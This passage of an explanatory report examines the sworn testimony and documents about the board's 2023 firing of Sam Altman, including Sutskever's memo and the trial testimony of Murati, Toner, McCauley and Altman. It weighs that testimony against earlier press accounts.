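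Taylor and Summers came closest to addressing those complaints in their reply in The Economist, where they wrote they had found Altman "consistently collegial with his management team". They were describing the six months after his return, and for about half of that time WilmerHale's lawyers were investigating the events that led to his firing.

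## What sworn testimony and documents showed

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, saying they had persuaded him to give $38 million to a nonprofit and then turned it into a for-profit business. OpenAI replied that Musk had known about the for-profit plan, had wanted to control the company and was suing because he regretted missing out on the money, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026).

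Musk lost his lawsuit on 18 May 2026, after a trial of about three weeks in Oakland, California. The advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, DW reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, although the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune (2026). Gulf News (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits of the case, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman was honest with OpenAI's directors.

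In the lawsuit, Musk's lawyers wanted to show that nobody should trust Altman, and his firing gave them plenty of material. They questioned under oath the people who had taken part in it. Unlike an anonymous source, a witness in court is named, can be prosecuted for lying and has to answer questions from the other side's lawyers.

### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors when they asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots he used came from Murati.

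On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He testified that this was his view at the time and that he thought "termination" was the right response. He sent the memo to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote and sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman.

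The Post's December report included the allegation that Altman set employees against each other, which was also in the memo. The public did not know about the memo then, so the match suggests that the Post's two sources knew what the directors had been considering.

The deposition complicates the Post's order of events, though. In the December report, employees' complaints led the directors to review Altman's conduct. Those complaints may have been news to the independent directors, but Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and that it had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one after several directors left in quick succession.

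At the trial on 11 May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had thought about taking action for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had also spent about a year collecting evidence, while a CNN report carried by Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates* said he had spent months doing so. His deposition gives more support for a year of thinking about it than for a year of collecting evidence.

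### How the YC story reached the directors

On the memo's second page, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors." He added that Altman had not managed YC well because he had created chaos, started lots of new projects and pitted people against each other.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever how he knew. He said Murati had told him. She was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who later assured staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance. Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap about it. The same page of questioning covered a claim about how Brockman had left an earlier employer, which Sutskever had also heard from Murati. He had not checked it with Brockman because, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

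The directors had a version of the YC story in writing before they fired Altman, and Sutskever had presented it to them as a precedent. This gives the November report's suggestion of a link more support than it had when the Post published it. But the account was secondhand and had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. It is good evidence of what they had read, but not of what happened at YC. Graham, who was directly involved, denies that anyone fired Altman from YC.

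Sutskever wrote the memo before the Post's article came out, so he cannot have taken the claim from it, but both could go back to the same talk among people who knew YC. The Post's sources attributed the departure to Altman putting his own interests first, while Sutskever attributed it to bad management. Sutskever's description of a president who kept starting new projects sounds closer to the account of Newcomer's source, who had called Altman too absentee.

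The passage probably had little influence on the decision. It was a small part of a 52-page document, and according to reporters, the reasons Toner and McCauley gave at the trial were about Altman's conduct at OpenAI. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, did bring up accusations from companies where Altman had worked before when he cross-examined Altman, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But Bloomberg's report on that day's testimony mentioned YC only because Altman holds his indirect interest in OpenAI through it.

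### The December report's claims under oath

Testimony supported the Post's central claim that senior leaders had complained to the board about Altman. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that in video testimony shown to the jury on 7 May, McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that OpenAI's senior leaders were expressing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's testimony that one starting point was when Sutskever reached out to confide some of his concerns. Sutskever's lawyer had earlier denied that he approached the board, which is hard to reconcile with her testimony.

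The December report described senior employees taking their complaints to the board. Sutskever, one of the main complainants, was himself a board member who wanted Altman removed and had a vote on the decision.

Murati confirmed the allegations that Altman caused chaos and set people against each other. In recorded testimony, she said she had worried that Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said that he was "creating chaos", pitted executives against one another and was at times deceptive with her and others. (Bloomberg reports that she said Musk created the chaos, which is probably a slip, since Musk had left the board in 2018 and her other complaints were about Altman.) The Post had also mentioned delays, and the closest match in the trial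 coverage is Sutskever's confirmation that he had written of a loss of trust and productivity.

Some of the memo's examples were weaker than their headings. In the section on pitting people against each other, Sutskever described a time when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he was faulting Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's conditions. That is a complaint about indecision, though a chief executive's indecision can leave colleagues fighting over the same job.

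The directors had at least one written allegation of retaliation. One section of the memo is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", and Sutskever included a screenshot of Murati's review of Altman with it. Murati also testified that Altman had undermined her role as technology chief. These allegations closely resemble the most specific incident in the December report, in which an unnamed employee described how Altman reacted to critical feedback. The employee may well have been Murati, but other executives could have had a similar experience. The Post also reported that several employees feared retaliation, which a memo section about one executive does not establish.

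Toner said in her 2024 podcast interview that two executives had used the phrase "psychological abuse", but she was not under oath. The memo's opening charge concerns lying, undermining people and setting them against each other. Khaleej Times does not report that Murati used the phrase in her testimony, and Reuters does not report that Sutskever used it in his. McCauley did speak of a "toxic culture", but she meant that other people at OpenAI were copying Altman's dishonesty, so her words do not confirm the abuse allegation.

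The absence of the phrase "psychological abuse" does not disprove the allegation. News reports quote only a small part of what witnesses say, and Musk's lawyers had more use for evidence that Altman lied than for evidence that he treated his staff badly. The executives may also have used the phrase to mean the contradictory statements, undermining and punishment for criticism that Murati described in court. If so, her sworn testimony supports their account of the conduct, and whether it amounted to abuse is a matter of judgement. The testimony does not show whether they meant something worse.

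The Post's sources had also said that several directors thought Altman lied to them while campaigning to remove Toner. Sutskever, one of the four directors who fired Altman, testified that he had talked to Altman about asking Toner to leave the board and had supported the idea at least at one point. He thought it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish her article, which he remembered as praising Anthropic. His support makes the attempt to remove her look less sinister, but it is not evidence about whether Altman misrepresented McCauley's view to get his way. McCauley included lies among the board's concerns, but The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony does not mention the alleged misrepresentation.

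The best-supported claim is that the directors felt unable to supervise Altman. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight". McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Both were describing their own reasons, so their testimony is firsthand. It also fits the Post's report that the employees' complaints were a major factor in the firing but not the only one.

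### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May. Molo first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so. Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it, The Mendocino Voice reported. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, instead attributing the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to Wang. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

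OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also described the firing as the result of a breakdown in trust. The old directors would agree that trust broke down, but they disagree with Altman about whose fault it was. Altman denies any intent to deceive, and only he can know his intent directly. But directors who are given wrong or incomplete information will find it hard to do their job even if nobody meant to deceive them.

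In the answers reporters quoted, Altman described his character and intentions but did not address particular incidents, such as the alleged retaliation against Murati. His lawyers later complained to the court of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. That fairly describes some of the memo, but Murati, for one, was testifying about how Altman had treated her.

### How much depends on Murati

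The testimony was four witnesses against one, but the four were not independent of one another. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, including one of texts between Altman and Brockman. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said in the deposition. He testified at the trial that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". The directors then relied on what Sutskever gave them.

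Murati testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, and the DSB is the safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever said he had thought he knew but realised in hindsight that he did not. The memo and the trial testimony therefore both rely on Murati's account of this conversation. She would know what Altman told her, but Kwon would be the best witness to whether it was true.

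Some of the evidence comes from people other than Murati. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Toner and McCauley dealt with Altman themselves as directors. Shivon Zilis, who left the board before the firing, testified that it had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. This supports Toner's complaint that Altman had not told the board about the release, although Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Several separate witnesses support the allegation that Altman was not open with his directors, but the allegations about his treatment of executives, which were new in the December report, depend heavily on Murati.

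The witnesses also had their own interests. Toner and McCauley were defending the most criticised decision of their careers. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, but Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company.

OpenAI's lawyer also raised doubt about Toner by asking about Anthropic. Sutskever recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was very unhappy about it, and remembered Toner as the most supportive of the directors. He did not know whether she or Anthropic made first contact, and the talks ended almost at once. The talks began after the firing, when OpenAI was in crisis, so they are weak evidence about why the directors fired Altman.

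### Murati's conduct that week

Murati had supplied much of the case for removing Altman, and she accepted the job of interim chief executive when the directors fired him. Yet she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification. When he texted her during the crisis to ask whether things were going "directionally good or bad", she replied, "Sam this is very bad," according to Ortutay and O'Brien.

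She may have wanted the directors to make Altman change his behaviour without dismissing him. Her lawyer's earlier denial that she had approached the board to get him fired is consistent with this, but Sutskever's testimony about their long discussions makes it harder to believe she was surprised that he might be dismissed. She may also have changed her mind once she saw the consequences, since she testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

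She already knew the screenshots when she demanded a justification, and Sutskever thought she had probably seen the finished memo too, though he did not definitely recall showing it to her. She may have thought the material did not justify a sudden firing, or she may have needed reasons she could give the staff. Her wish to keep Altman does not mean she had invented her complaints, since people often put up with a difficult boss when they think the alternative is the end of the company.

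Sutskever also reversed himself and gave a similar reason. He said at the trial that he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company. In his deposition, he recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Toner, he recalled, replied that this would be consistent with OpenAI's mission, but he disagreed with her. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

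### A rushed decision

Sutskever testified that the process leading to Altman's removal had been "rushed", and he blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". His criticism is more damaging than it would be from one of Altman's allies, because he had helped bring about the removal. WilmerHale likewise found that the directors acted without a full inquiry.

In the memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including his colleagues Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he had not discussed it with the other directors. To his knowledge, nobody on the board had spoken to Peter Welinder, whom he had named as a witness. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who according to the memo had attended meetings between Murati and Altman. The independent directors may have made enquiries without his knowledge, since Toner has described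 a series of conversations with executives that October.

Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations, but he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation". Investigating the YC story further would have meant asking his colleague Lightcap.
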